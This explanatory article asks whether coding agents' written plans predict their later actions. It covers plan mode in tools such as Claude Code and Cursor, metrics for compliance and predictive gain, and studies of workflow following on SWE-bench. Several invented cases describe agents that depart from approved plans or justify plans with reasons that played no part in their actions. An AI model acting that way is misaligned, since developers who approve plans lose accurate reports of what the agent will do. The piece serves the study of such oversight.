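# Do the plans that coding agents write predict what they then do?

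## What a coding agent's plan is, and what it means for a plan to predict behaviour

A coding agent is a language model that reads a code repository, edits files and runs commands in a loop until it marks the task as done. Programmers use coding agents to fix bugs, add features and move old code to new systems, and a single request can lead to dozens of actions. Many agents first write a plan, a short document listing the files to change, the order of the work and the tests that should pass at the end. A developer reads the plan, may correct it, and approves it. The agent then carries out the work, often without further approval.

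A developer who approves work in this way relies on the agent to do roughly what it wrote. Checking whether that reliance was justified takes more than comparing the plan with the agent's full record of its actions. An agent can follow a plan that it would have followed anyway, in which case the developer learned little from reading it. It can also abandon a plan for good reasons.

### The agent, its harness and the record of a run

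A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the harness or scaffold, gives it tools, permissions and context. The harness extracts a command from the model's text, runs it, and returns the result to the model. Claude Code, made by Anthropic, is a commercial harness, and SWE-agent is a research one. The choice of harness changes behaviour a good deal. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) classifies the actions in 143,209 recorded runs. Claude Opus 4.7 made 92.4% of its edits with the built-in editing tool under Claude Code, but only 37.0% under a harness that resembles SWE-agent. The effort setting also changes behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code averaged 31.3 actions per task at low effort and 54.4 at extra-high effort. An "agent" is therefore a model together with its harness and settings,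 and each such combination has to be tested separately to find out whether it follows its plans.

A run's trajectory is the full record, in order, of the model's messages, its tool calls and their results. The messages may include a chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before an answer or action, which products may hide or summarise. Many models now write long chains of thought because of reasoning training, which is reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that rewards a model for the outcome it reaches after writing out its reasoning. A model that solves the task by a route it never wrote down gets the same reward as one that stated every step in advance, so this kind of training does not by itself push a model towards writing plans that accurately predict its actions.

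Most of the measurements come from SWE-bench, a family of public test suites. Each task starts from a real issue, usually a bug report, filed against a software project on the code-hosting site GitHub. The agent receives the code and the text of the issue, and automated tests decide whether its change passes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes SWE-bench Verified as a subset of 500 tasks that people screened by hand. SWE-bench Pro is harder, and its makers selected code by licence to reduce the chance that a model had been trained on it. This matters for plans as well as scores, because a model trained on the fix could write a very accurate plan from memory. That accuracy would not necessarily carry over to a company's private code. The tests judge only the finished code, so a pass is not evidence that the agent followed its plan.

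### Plan mode, step by step

Plan mode is a product setting in which the agent is supposed to investigate and propose a plan, and to edit only after approval. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's documentation page *Permission modes*, the user switches it on with a key combination or a short command at the start of a request. Claude then reads files, runs shell commands to explore, and writes a plan. Claude Code blocks edits to the source until the user approves the plan, except in terminal sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass all permission checks.

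In *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2025) reports that, as of December 2025, the mode was mostly a short extra prompt with four phases. The agent first reads code and asks questions until it understands the request. It then designs an approach, reviews the design against what the user wanted, and writes the plan to a text file, including the paths of the critical files it means to modify. Ronacher could find only the prompt's wording to keep the agent from editing other files, so the block described in the current documentation appears to have been added later. Google's equivalent uses the harness to restrict the agent. Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin (2026), in *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI*, describe a read-only mode that limits the agent to a subset of its tools. These restrictions matter for prediction because if the agent edits files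 before the plan is approved, the plan partly reports work already done.

When the plan is ready, a Claude Code user can approve it and let the agent edit without further prompts, approve it and check each edit, or send it back with comments. The user can also edit the plan in a text editor. After approval, the harness reads the plan file from disk and the same model starts work from it. One setting lets the user clear the planning context at that point. The model then keeps the plan but loses the rest of its investigation, including whatever it ruled out.

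The coding tool Cursor works in much the same way. Cursor's *Plan Mode* lists five steps: the agent asks clarifying questions, researches the code, and writes the plan; the user reviews and edits it, then clicks to build. Smith's announcement of the feature for the company, also titled *Plan Mode*, says that the plan is a Markdown file (plain text with simple formatting) with file paths and code references, and that users can add or remove items. The user may therefore have written some of the plan before the agent starts to carry it out. If a developer adds a file to the plan and the agent then edits that file, the match shows that the agent followed an instruction at least as much as it shows that the agent predicted its own behaviour.

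For *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026) searched 36,710 software projects on GitHub and found 85 plan files in ten of them. The plans averaged 876 words, and the longest had 5,227. Of the 85 files, 54 had sections on implementation steps, 46 on files and locations, and 40 on testing. The sample is narrow, since 66 of the plans came from a single project, most of them from one contributor, and developers who save plans in a public repository are unusual. Still, the findings matter for measurement, because a researcher cannot score a plan's prediction of which files the agent will change if the plan does not specify any files.

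A plan can look complete and still leave out a file that its own steps would normally change. Anthropic's *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*, a lesson from a training course, gives a sample plan for a page where customers check the status of an insurance claim. The plan lists three files that will change: a new status panel, a server route and a test. Its third step is to add the panel to the site's navigation, which would normally mean editing a navigation file, but the list doesn't include one. A developer who approved this plan based on its file list would probably see a fourth file in the finished change.

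### Three documents with one name

An agent-written plan, like the sample above, is a task-specific account of intended steps, files or checks that the agent writes before acting. Two other kinds of text are also often called plans, and the research literature does not always separate them.

An instructed workflow is a general sequence of phases that a person writes into the prompt for the agent to follow. SWE-agent's prompt contains one, which Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) call a plan in *From Plan to Action*. It has four phases: navigate to the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch. The workflow is identical for every issue, and Liu and colleagues describe it as "advisory" because the harness doesn't enforce it. Checking whether an agent keeps to it tests how well the agent follows instructions. The workflow doesn't specify which files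 the agent will change in a particular repository.

A specification is usually longer and describes the result: what the new feature must do, for whom, within what limits. In the workflow that Anthropic teaches in the same course, an approved specification, `spec.md`, comes first, and the agent derives from it a second document, `plan.md`, with the files, the order of work and the tests. Many different sets of edits can satisfy one specification, so an agent can meet it in full while nobody could have guessed from it which files would change. (Standing files such as `AGENTS.md`, in which a project keeps its conventions and build commands for any agent that comes along, belong to neither kind. They describe the project and no task in particular.)

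Only evidence on agent-written plans directly helps a developer decide whether to approve a plan they have just read. Evidence on instructed workflows shows whether agents follow a person's general advice, and evidence on specifications shows whether the product is right.

### Four ways a plan can relate to what follows

Prediction is how much better an observer can forecast the agent's actions with the plan than without it. Compliance is how closely the executed steps match the planned steps in coverage and order, whatever the cause. Influence is how much the agent's actions change when somebody changes only the plan's content. Honesty about reasons is whether the reasons the agent gives for its plan are the ones that led it to choose that plan. In ordinary speech, "the agent did what it said" can mean all four, and a good run has all four. But a run can also have some of them without the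 others, as some invented cases show.

Suppose an agent handles every bug the same way: it reads the code, writes a failing test, patches the code, and reruns the tests. If its plan lists those four steps, the agent will comply with it perfectly. The plan also correctly predicts what the agent does, but only because it restates a habit. A colleague who had watched the agent for a week would have made the same prediction without reading the plan, and the agent would do the same thing if the developer deleted it. The plan gives no reasons, so the question of whether its stated reasons are honest does not arise.

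Now suppose a different agent proposes to "rewrite the module" whenever it has failed to find the cause of a bug. A colleague who has noticed this pattern reads the plan and correctly expects the agent to search through log files for a long time, then make a tiny patch somewhere else. Reading the plan improves her prediction, even though the agent carries out almost none of it and would have behaved the same under any other plan. The agent also justified the plan with a judgement about the module that played no part in what it did.

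A plan can influence an agent's behaviour in ways a reader would not expect. For example, a plan might mention under "risks" that one test sometimes fails at random. After rereading that sentence, the agent could spend half the run on the test, whose file it would otherwise never have opened. No step in the plan proposed this work, so the developer who approved the plan had no reason to expect it.

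A plan can honestly state an agent's reasons and still fail to predict what the agent does. For example, an agent may write that it will change the export module because the error message points there, and that may be its true reason. If its first command then shows that a script generates the module, editing it by hand would be pointless, and the agent works on something else.

Each relation needs its own kind of study. Liu and colleagues measure compliance by labelling each action with a phase and comparing the labels with the workflow in the prompt. Measuring influence requires an experiment that alters the plan. Tests of chain-of-thought faithfulness examine honesty, typically by planting a cue that sways the model and checking whether its reasoning mentions the cue. Researchers define "faithfulness" differently, however. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026)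 uses it only for explanations that are consistent with the model's decision process, and uses "simulatability" for how well people can predict a model's outputs from its explanations. Other researchers treat simulatability as part of faithfulness.

### Prediction as a gain over the task alone

Among those who do so are Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, who hold that an explanation is faithful to the extent that someone who has read it can better guess the model's answers to similar questions. Their test makes the idea measurable. A model answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient with certain symptoms has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees a similar patient who differs in at most two features and guesses what the first model will answer, once without the explanation and once with it. The difference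 is the simulatability gain:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Because a predictor that already does well has little room to improve, they also divide the gain by the room that was left:

normalised gain = gain ÷ (1 − accuracy without the explanation)

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, explanations raised the predictor's accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11.0% to 36.5% of the possible improvement. These were classification questions with two possible answers, and the explanation concerned an answer that the predictor had already seen. A plan is written before the behaviour, which is a long series of edits and commands, but the same kind of comparison applies. The predictive faithfulness of a plan is how much better an observer can forecast the agent's later actions with the plan than without it. The simplest baseline is an observer who sees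 only the task.

Suppose customers of an online shop report that a discount code sometimes applies twice. The agent's plan lists three files: `discounts.py`, `cart.py` and `test_discounts.py`. The agent then edits four: `discounts.py`, `test_discounts.py`, `checkout.py` and `receipts.py`. An observer who has read only the bug report guesses `discounts.py` and `models.py`. For either forecast, precision is the share of forecast files that the agent edited, recall is the share of edited files that were forecast, and F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum.

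| Forecast | Files named | Of these, edited | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the plan | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | 2/4 = 1/2 | 0.57 |
| From the task alone | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.33 |

The gain is 0.57 − 0.33 = 0.24. The normalised gain is 0.36, so the plan closed a little over a third of the distance between the task-only guess and a perfect forecast. The definition includes the task-only guess because an F1 of 0.57 is hard to interpret on its own. It might be no better than guesswork in a project with six files, but impressive in one with six thousand.

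The result still depends on what the observer knows. If the second observer also knows that this agent always edits the test file for the module it repairs, she guesses `discounts.py` and `test_discounts.py`. Both are right, so her precision is 1, her recall is 1/2 and her F1 is 0.67. The plan's gain over her guess is about −0.10, because the plan has one wrong entry, `cart.py`.

These better-informed observers might do well, because agents seem to have recognisable habits. Badertdinov and Golubev summarised each agent's behaviour in eight numbers, such as the share of actions spent exploring and how often the agent checked its work after an edit, leaving out task outcomes and tool names. They computed these profiles on one half of their repositories and matched them against profiles from the other half. Among 111 agents, the closest match was the right agent 85.1% of the time, against 0.9%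 by chance. The agents had not all worked on the same mix of tasks, so some of that accuracy may come from the tasks, as Badertdinov and Golubev acknowledge. A smaller comparison of 16 agents, on a balanced set of tasks in five programming languages, gave 90.3% against 6.25% by chance, so the task mix is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Some individual habits are also very consistent, such as Claude Opus 5's use of a quiet-output option in 99.8% of its calls to a common testing tool, compared with 22.7% for Opus 4.6.

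Such habits are the agent's default behaviour, meaning what it does on the same task without a plan, and they limit how much a plan can add to a prediction. Liu and colleagues removed the workflow from SWE-agent's prompt and found that one model, Devstral-small, mostly went through the same four phases anyway. An observer who knows such an agent's record learns almost nothing from a plan to navigate, reproduce, patch and validate. The profiles don't show which files an agent will edit, so a plan can add most there. A good study would report how much the plan improves prediction over at least two baselines: an observer who knows only the task, and one who also knows how the agent usually works.

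### How far ahead, and in how much detail

A plan can predict just the next command or everything up to the end of the task. Predicting the whole task is much harder, because late actions depend on results the agent hasn't seen when it writes the plan, such as whether a test fails and what the error message says. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that wrote a plan and then acted with it merely in view. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3.6-35B carried out the declared steps in order for 22.3% of its plans with four or five steps, and for 5.9% of its plans with eight to ten. Part of that drop comes from the measure, which requires every step that can be scored to appear in sequence. If each step independently had a 90% chance of going to plan, a five-step plan would be carried out in full 59% of the time and a ten-step plan 35%. Longer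 plans may also belong to harder tasks. Whatever the cause, a developer can expect a long plan to be followed from start to finish much less often than a short one.

How well a plan predicts behaviour depends on its level of detail as much as on how far ahead it looks. A plan can describe phases, files, lines or commands, in increasing detail, and it can predict well at one level and badly at the next. A prediction that the agent will read some code and then change some is nearly always right but not useful. Exact commands are hard to predict because they vary even between runs of the same agent on the same task. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times each on 19 office-style tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender, and compared the runs on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement averaged 0.87 on which tools the agent used and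 in what order, and 0.69 on the arguments, meaning exactly what the agent typed into those tools. The benchmark is small and contains no programming, and the argument score also falls when two runs pick different tools, so the gap does not reflect wording alone. Still, one would expect the same pattern in coding. The differences in arguments showed no significant link with whether a run succeeded, so a plan that gets the order of work right but the exact search terms wrong is probably still accurate about what matters to the developer.

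For someone approving a change, files are usually the natural level at which to compare it with the plan. They show which parts of a system are affected and who should review them, and both the plan and the finished change can list them. But the comparison is coarse, because two changes to the same file may have nothing else in common.

### The ceiling set by run-to-run variation

If an agent does different things on different attempts at the same task with the same plan, even an ideal observer will make some errors in predicting its behaviour.

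In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two harnesses on the whole of SWE-bench Verified, ten times per task at each of two randomness settings, for a total of 60,000 runs. Two runs of the same agent on the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of the record. For one model, DeepSWE-preview, the median point of divergence was the fifth token (a token is a word or fragment of a word). With the randomness setting at zero, where the model should in theory always choose the most likely next token, the median was still only the 56th token. The runs also differed in whether they solved the task. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% in at least one of five attempts, and 15.5% in all five.

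One of their examples shows how this interacts with the level of detail. Qwen3-32B was asked twice, at the zero setting, to change how a class in the Django web framework loops over pages. The two runs were identical for the first 93 tokens. Then one searched a single file that it assumed was the right one, and the other searched the whole directory. Both found the right code, but the first run failed because it put the new method in the wrong place, which broke the file. The second succeeded. A plan that named that one file would have correctly predicted both runs but given no hint of which would work.

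A divergent token is weak evidence of different behaviour, though, since two runs may word a thought differently and still edit the same lines. Bjarnason and colleagues did not measure how far the edited files overlapped, and their models were open-weight systems some distance behind the current leaders. Studies in other settings also found that repeated runs differ. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports that on identical inputs Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced an average of 2.3 distinct sequences of actions per task and Llama 3.1 70B produced 4.2. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026), ten repetitions of one coding task on the same code differed widely, and the number of files the agent read was among the measures that varied most.

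To estimate the ceiling on prediction accuracy, a researcher can run the agent many times on the same task and measure how often the runs agree. Agreement between pairs of runs slightly understates the accuracy a forecaster could achieve. Suppose an agent edits file X in six runs out of ten and file Y in the other four. Two runs picked at random agree 52% of the time, but a forecaster who always predicts X is right 60% of the time, which is the best anyone can do without further information.

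A plan may provide that information. If the choice between X and Y depends on what the agent happened to look at while investigating, the agent has already made the choice by the time the plan exists, and the plan can disclose it. The fair ceiling on how well a plan can predict behaviour is therefore the agreement between repeated executions of *that plan*, which may be much higher than the agreement between fresh attempts at the task. The difference between the two ceilings roughly measures how much the planning stage settles. Estimating it takes many runs per task, and executing each plan only once can't show whether a mismatch comes from a misleading plan or an erratic agent.

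### Deviations with and without good cause

An agent deviates from its plan when it contradicts the plan, leaves out a planned step or does something the plan didn't include. Every deviation lowers the plan's predictive score, even when a competent engineer would have done the same. A deviation is justified if the agent learned something after writing the plan that gave it a reason to change course. Otherwise it is unjustified, as when the agent drifts into cleaning up unrelated code or skips a test because it lost track of having said it would write one.

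In the discount example, two of the agent's four edits were outside the plan. Suppose a test failed halfway through and revealed that `receipts.py` calculated the discount a second time. The agent was then right to edit that file, and keeping to the three planned files would have left the bug in place. Suppose instead that the agent opened `receipts.py` by accident and reformatted it. The F1 score is 0.57 in both cases, and only the trajectory shows whether a failing test led to the edit.

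Something similar happens when agents are told to follow a workflow. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the bug on easier issues, where the description probably contained enough to locate the fault, and followed the workflow more closely on harder ones. Its failed runs were slightly more compliant than its successful ones, though the difference was well within chance, so a higher compliance score did not indicate better work.

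The lower predictive score is still correct. The developer approved changes to three files and got changes to four, two of them unexpected, and needs to look at those two however good the agent's reasons were. Anthropic's course treats such departures as routine and tells teams to update `plan.md` in the same commit. That is sensible record-keeping, but the updated plan will match the code because someone rewrote it to match, so a test of prediction has to use the version that the developer approved.

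## Studies of agents given a fixed workflow to follow

The largest study of whether coding agents follow a plan gave them a fixed workflow instead of having them write their own. Liu and colleagues made several altered versions of the four-phase workflow in SWE-agent's prompt and compared 21,120 trajectories with the version each agent had received. The workflow lists phases but no files, so the results are evidence about whether agents comply with a plan and, where the wording was changed, whether the plan influences what they do. They can't show how well a plan predicts particular edits. The study is still relevant to agent-written plans because it also recorded what each agent did without a workflow, and much of the apparent compliance was behavior the agents showed anyway.

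They ran SWE-agent with four models: GPT-5 mini, a closed reasoning model from OpenAI; DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model; DeepSeek-V3, an open general-purpose model; and Devstral-small, a smaller coding model from Mistral. Each model attempted 497 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and a small set from SWE-bench Pro, under eight settings.

| Setting | What the prompt asks for |
|---|---|
| Standard | navigate, reproduce, patch, validate |
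| No workflow | only that the agent resolve the issue |
| No reproduction | navigate, patch, validate |
| No validation | navigate, reproduce, patch |
| Existing tests added | run existing tests, navigate, reproduce, patch, validate, run existing tests |
| Summary added | the standard phases, then a summary of the changes |
| Reordered | navigate, patch, reproduce, validate |
| Reminder | the standard phases, repeated to the agent every five steps |

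### Turning commands into a score

A program labels each action in a run with a phase. Reading files and listing directories count as navigation, and edits to the application's code count as patching. Writing or running a new test counts as reproduction if the agent has not yet edited any application code, and as validation afterwards. Running tests that were already in the repository counts as regression testing, which is not part of the plan unless the prompt asks for it. Environment checks and similar tasks get a "general" label. Agents often type short Python programs straight into the terminal, so the labelling program also parses that code for signs of a test, such as assertions or imports of testing libraries.

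Two of the researchers checked the program's labels by labelling 320 actions by hand without seeing its answers. Agreement among the three sets of labels was very high, at 0.99 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. But the sample was probably easy to label. It consisted of the first action in each of the four phases, from 20 runs per model, which adds up to 320 only if every sampled run contained all four phases, and three of the four models often skipped reproduction. The first test or edit in a run also tends to be easy to recognise, so the check is weaker evidence about messier actions later in the run.

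Liu and colleagues then compute three ratios. Let Φ be the set of phases in the plan, m the number of phases in it, and A the set of phases that appear in the run.

phase compliance = |Φ ∩ A| ÷ |Φ|

order compliance = LIS(i₁, …, iₘ) ÷ m

phase fidelity = |Φ| ÷ |Φ ∪ A|

In the second formula, i₁ is the point in the run at which the plan's first phase first appears, i₂ the same for the second phase, and so on. LIS stands for the length of the longest increasing subsequence, which here means the largest number of phases that first appear in the planned order. Skipping a phase lowers phase compliance, and doing a kind of work outside the plan lowers phase fidelity. The overall score is the geometric mean of the three:

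plan compliance = (phase compliance × order compliance × phase fidelity)^(1/3)

In one example run, the agent reads code for three steps, patches it in the fourth, and submits. It skips reproduction and validation, so phase compliance is 2/4, or 0.5. Two of the four phases appear in the right order, so order compliance is also 0.5. The agent does nothing outside the plan, so phase fidelity is 1. The overall score is the cube root of the product of these three scores, which is 0.63. In another example, the agent covers all four phases but tries to reproduce the bug before reading any code. The phases first appear at positions 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest increasing run of those numbers is 1, 8, 10, so order compliance is 3/4 and the overall score is 0.91. Both runs failed to fix the bug.

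A score of 0.63 is generous for a run with no testing, and it doesn't mean that the agent did 63% of what the prompt asked. The score also depends only on the first appearance of each phase, so an agent that reads one file, writes one test, makes one edit and reruns the test scores 1, as does an agent that repeats that cycle forty times. Liu and colleagues found almost no correlation between compliance and the complexity of a run, even though runs averaged 64 loops for Devstral-small and only four for DeepSeek-V3.

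### Compliance by model, and its link with success

Under the standard workflow, Devstral-small almost always went through all four phases in order, but it also did much that the prompt hadn't asked for, which lowered its fidelity. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproduction and, like Devstral-small, often ran the repository's existing tests. DeepSeek-V3 hardly ever strayed outside the four phases (its phase fidelity was 0.99), but it often left some out or took them in the wrong order. DeepSeek-R1 complied least. Both DeepSeek models often tried to reproduce the bug before looking at the code.

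Compliance was higher overall in runs that solved the issue. This link was clear for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, but absent or slightly reversed for GPT-5 mini. The table shows how the link varied by model under five of the altered settings. Each cell gives the average compliance score of runs that solved the issue, followed by that of runs that did not.

| Model | No reproduction | No validation | Existing tests added | Reordered | Reminder |
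|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 0.80 / 0.76 | 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.91 / 0.89 | 0.84 / 0.81 | 0.92 / 0.91 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.88 / 0.87 | 0.72 / 0.72 | 0.79 / 0.82 | 0.73 / 0.78 | 0.75 / 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.77 / 0.76 | 0.78 / 0.79 | 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.85 / 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.68 / 0.46 | 0.65 / 0.34 | 0.71 / 0.49 | 0.71 / 0.42 |

Only DeepSeek-R1 has a large gap, and the gap probably has little to do with following a plan. When Liu and colleagues removed the reproduction phase, the model wrote malformed tool calls on 349 tasks. It wrote the calls as ordinary text, so the harness had nothing to execute, and the runs ended after repeated errors. Such a run neither covers the phases nor fixes the bug, so it lowers both compliance and success. In the setting without validation, DeepSeek-R1's failed runs covered on average a fifth of a three-phase plan,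 less than one phase.

GPT-5 mini's small reversal also has a plausible explanation. It followed the workflow more closely on harder issues, which agents tend to fail. Comparing an agent's successes with its failures therefore mixes the effect of its behaviour with the effect of the task's difficulty. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) demonstrated this problem for run length in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, using 9,374 trajectories from 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified. Every agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones. But when they compared different agents on the same task, the successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for the failed runs. Nobody has repeated that within-task comparison for plan compliance.

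Liu and colleagues conclude that developers should use compliance as a warning signal during a run and should not train agents to maximise it. Some agents do well while skipping a phase. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that the Trae harness running ByteDance's Doubao model solved 78% of tasks while spending 0.1% of its steps on validation.

### Agents with no workflow

Without a workflow, the agent received the issue and a general instruction to make the changes the issue called for. Devstral-small still mostly went through the standard four phases. GPT-5 mini followed part of the workflow and often left out reproduction, which it also tended to skip when the prompt asked for it. The two DeepSeek models mostly just found the code and patched it.

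Devstral-small's near-perfect coverage of the four phases under the standard workflow therefore mostly reflects how Mistral trained it. GPT-5 mini's past behavior predicts its actions better than the workflow does, because the workflow calls for a reproduction test that the agent usually leaves out. If a plan matches an agent's habits, the agent will appear to follow it whether or not it took the plan into account. This could happen even more easily with a plan the agent wrote itself, because the habits that shape its actions presumably also shape what it writes.

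Every model solved fewer issues without the workflow. The drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini but much larger for the DeepSeek models, especially DeepSeek-R1, even though the DeepSeek models had followed the workflow least closely. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that a plan can steer an agent's step-by-step reasoning even when the agent doesn't follow it properly, and they note that the DeepSeek runs became shorter and simpler without the workflow. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, and DeepSeek-R1 also reacted badly to several other prompt changes, so part of its drop may come from a general sensitivity to such changes.

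Each model also solved some issues only without the workflow: 34 for GPT-5 mini, 28 for Devstral-small, 23 for DeepSeek-V3 and 11 for DeepSeek-R1. Most of these were due to chance, and the counts fell to 4, 16, 4 and 7 after allowing for variation between runs. In the cases that Liu and colleagues read by hand, the agent followed the instruction to reproduce the bug, wrote a faulty test, and then spent the run trying to pass it. Without the instruction, the same model skipped the test and wrote the correct patch. They suspect that it had seen the fix in training.

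### Removing, moving and adding phases

Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini both wrote reproduction tests less often when the prompt listed the other three phases than when it listed none. Leaving the step out of the plan discouraged it, even though the prompt didn't forbid it. Devstral-small still did some work out of habit. Its phase fidelity fell to 0.53 in solved runs, which for a three-phase plan means that it did two or three kinds of unplanned work in a typical run. Both models solved notably fewer issues, and Liu and colleagues conclude that an incomplete plan can do more harm than no plan. A developer about to approve a plan without a testing step therefore has a reason to add one, since the agent may not test by default when its plan omits testing.

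Removing validation from the workflow hurt GPT-5 mini badly because it relied on those tests to catch its own wrong patches. The removal hurt DeepSeek-V3 only slightly, as expected, since that model rarely validated without the workflow.

The reordered workflow told agents to patch straight after navigation and to write the reproduction test later. Devstral-small did not follow the new order. Its order compliance in solved runs was 0.75, exactly the score for an agent that covers all four phases in the old order (navigate, reproduce, patch, validate), because three of the four are in the right relative order for the new workflow (navigate, patch, reproduce, validate). DeepSeek-V3 often went directly from navigation to patching, as instructed, but it had tended to do so without any workflow. It solved 196 issues instead of 191, but this improvement was noise, since its solve rate on the tasks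 where its results were stable from run to run went from 38.3% to 38%.

Adding the repository's existing tests to the workflow gave the clearest case of a score rising because the plan was changed to match what the agent already did. Devstral-small ran those tests even when the workflow didn't list them. Its phase fidelity was 0.80 with the four standard phases and a reminder, because the tests counted as extra work, and 1.00 once the plan included them. GPT-5 mini did change its behaviour, running the existing tests first, where the new workflow had put them. Neither model's success rate changed by more than chance might explain. DeepSeek-V3's success rate fell more, and Liu and colleagues think the long output of the early tests led it to fix the test environment instead of looking for the bug.

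A request for a closing summary had little effect on three of the models, since the summary comes after the bug-fixing work. DeepSeek-R1 again did badly, with malformed tool calls on 413 tasks. The request can hardly have misled it about how to fix a bug, which supports the view that its results reflect the model's instability more than its response to plans.

The reminder setting tests a different explanation for deviations, that an agent choosing each action from its recent context may lose track of the plan as file contents, error messages and its own reasoning accumulate. Repeating the workflow every five steps reduced violations and raised the number of issues solved, and the gain held up on the stable tasks. It was the only prompt change that improved results consistently, but it did not make the agents fully compliant. GPT-5 mini's phase compliance in solved runs was 0.71, meaning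 it still left out a little more than one phase in four. No setting repeated other text every five steps, so the study can't separate the effect of the workflow's content from that of a regular interruption.

Liu and colleagues ran the standard workflow three times to check for run-to-run variation and found statistically significant differences between the three sets of results. They then kept only the tasks that a model had solved every time or failed every time: 401 of 497 for GPT-5 mini, 323 for DeepSeek-V3, 308 for Devstral-small and 287 for DeepSeek-R1. Compliance on these tasks was nearly identical to compliance on the full set, and the effects of the altered workflows had the same pattern. However, each altered workflow appears to have been run only once, since the total of 21,120 trajectories equals 528 tasks times four models times ten runs, which fits three runs of the standard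 workflow and one of each altered version. A task also counted as stable if its outcome was the same each time, even if the agent reached it by different routes. A small difference between two altered workflows could therefore still be chance.

### The same habits in other agents

None of the four was a frontier model in 2026, and a stronger model might follow instructions more closely. Two other analyses cover more capable models, but neither scored compliance directly.

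nilenso's *Trajectory shapes*, an analysis on a software company's blog, compares Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 on SWE-bench Pro, using 730 runs of each from October 2025. Both ran in SWE-agent with the same five-step workflow: read the relevant code, write a script that reproduces the error, edit the source, rerun the script, and think about edge cases. The two models worked very differently. On average Sonnet 4.5 made its first edit 35% of the way through a run and GPT-5 made its first halfway through. Sonnet 4.5 took about three verification steps for every edit, and often reran passing tests when no code had changed. GPT-5 took about one verification step for every three edits, and around 40% of its runs contained none, although two of the five instructions concern checking the fix.

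That 40% is probably too high. About a fifth of GPT-5's steps were failed tool calls, many of them to an editing tool that exists in OpenAI's own harness but not in SWE-agent, and the charts leave out failed calls. The failed calls included 759 attempts to run a script and 155 to run a test suite, some of which must have been attempts to verify. Even so, both models had the same prompt, harness and tasks, so the difference in working style has to come from the models.

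The analysis also covers sessions by the programmer Mario Zechner, who uses a harness called Pi and starts each session by telling the agent to read all the related code, propose a fix, and change nothing until he says so. This is close to plan mode. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 made their first edit 47% of the way through these sessions, and GPT-5.4 made its first at 63%. Both families started editing later than in the benchmark runs, and the gap between them was about the same, at 16 percentage points instead of 15. That would fit an instruction that shifts the models' editing habits without replacing them. But the models, harness and tasks were also different, and Zechner was steering the agents as they worked, so nilenso rightly warns against a direct comparison.

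Mehtiyev and Assunção examined whether agents adapt to the task. For six agents, they compared three habits with the size of the correct fix: how long the agent waits before its first edit, how much of the early part of the run it spends editing, and how much of the whole run it spends validating. These habits barely changed with the size of the fix. Claude 3 Opus in SWE-agent edited immediately on every task, and Claude Sonnet 4 in OpenHands, another research harness, waited until about the tenth step on every task. Agents can differ on this, as Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini, which was not among the 19 agents Mehtiyev and Assunção studied, changed its approach with difficulty. If an agent's habits are fixed, a forecast based on its past runs should carry over from easy tasks to hard ones, so a phase-level plan would add little.

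They also compared the same model under two prompts. SWE-agent's instructions run to about 350 characters, while OpenHands sets out an eight-phase workflow in 5,602. The model's choice of tools differed between the two, but it did nearly the same amount of validation, 18.2 actions per run against 20.0. Moving from SWE-agent to OpenHands raised the share of tasks solved by 19.4 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by 3.8 for Claude Sonnet 4. Mehtiyev and Assunção infer that stronger models rely more on their own strategy and less on the prompt. But the harnesses also differ in their tools and in how they manage context, so the smaller gain can't be attributed to the workflow text alone, and each agent ran only once on each task. If stronger models do rely less on the prompt, a detailed workflow is even less useful for predicting what a current model will do than it was for the models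 in these studies.

### How far to trust the benchmarks

All of these results come from SWE-bench Verified or SWE-bench Pro, and both have serious faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) calls the benchmark increasingly contaminated, meaning that its tasks and their solutions have entered models' training data. According to the AI news site The Decoder, OpenAI found that three leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, had memorised some of the original fixes. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement.

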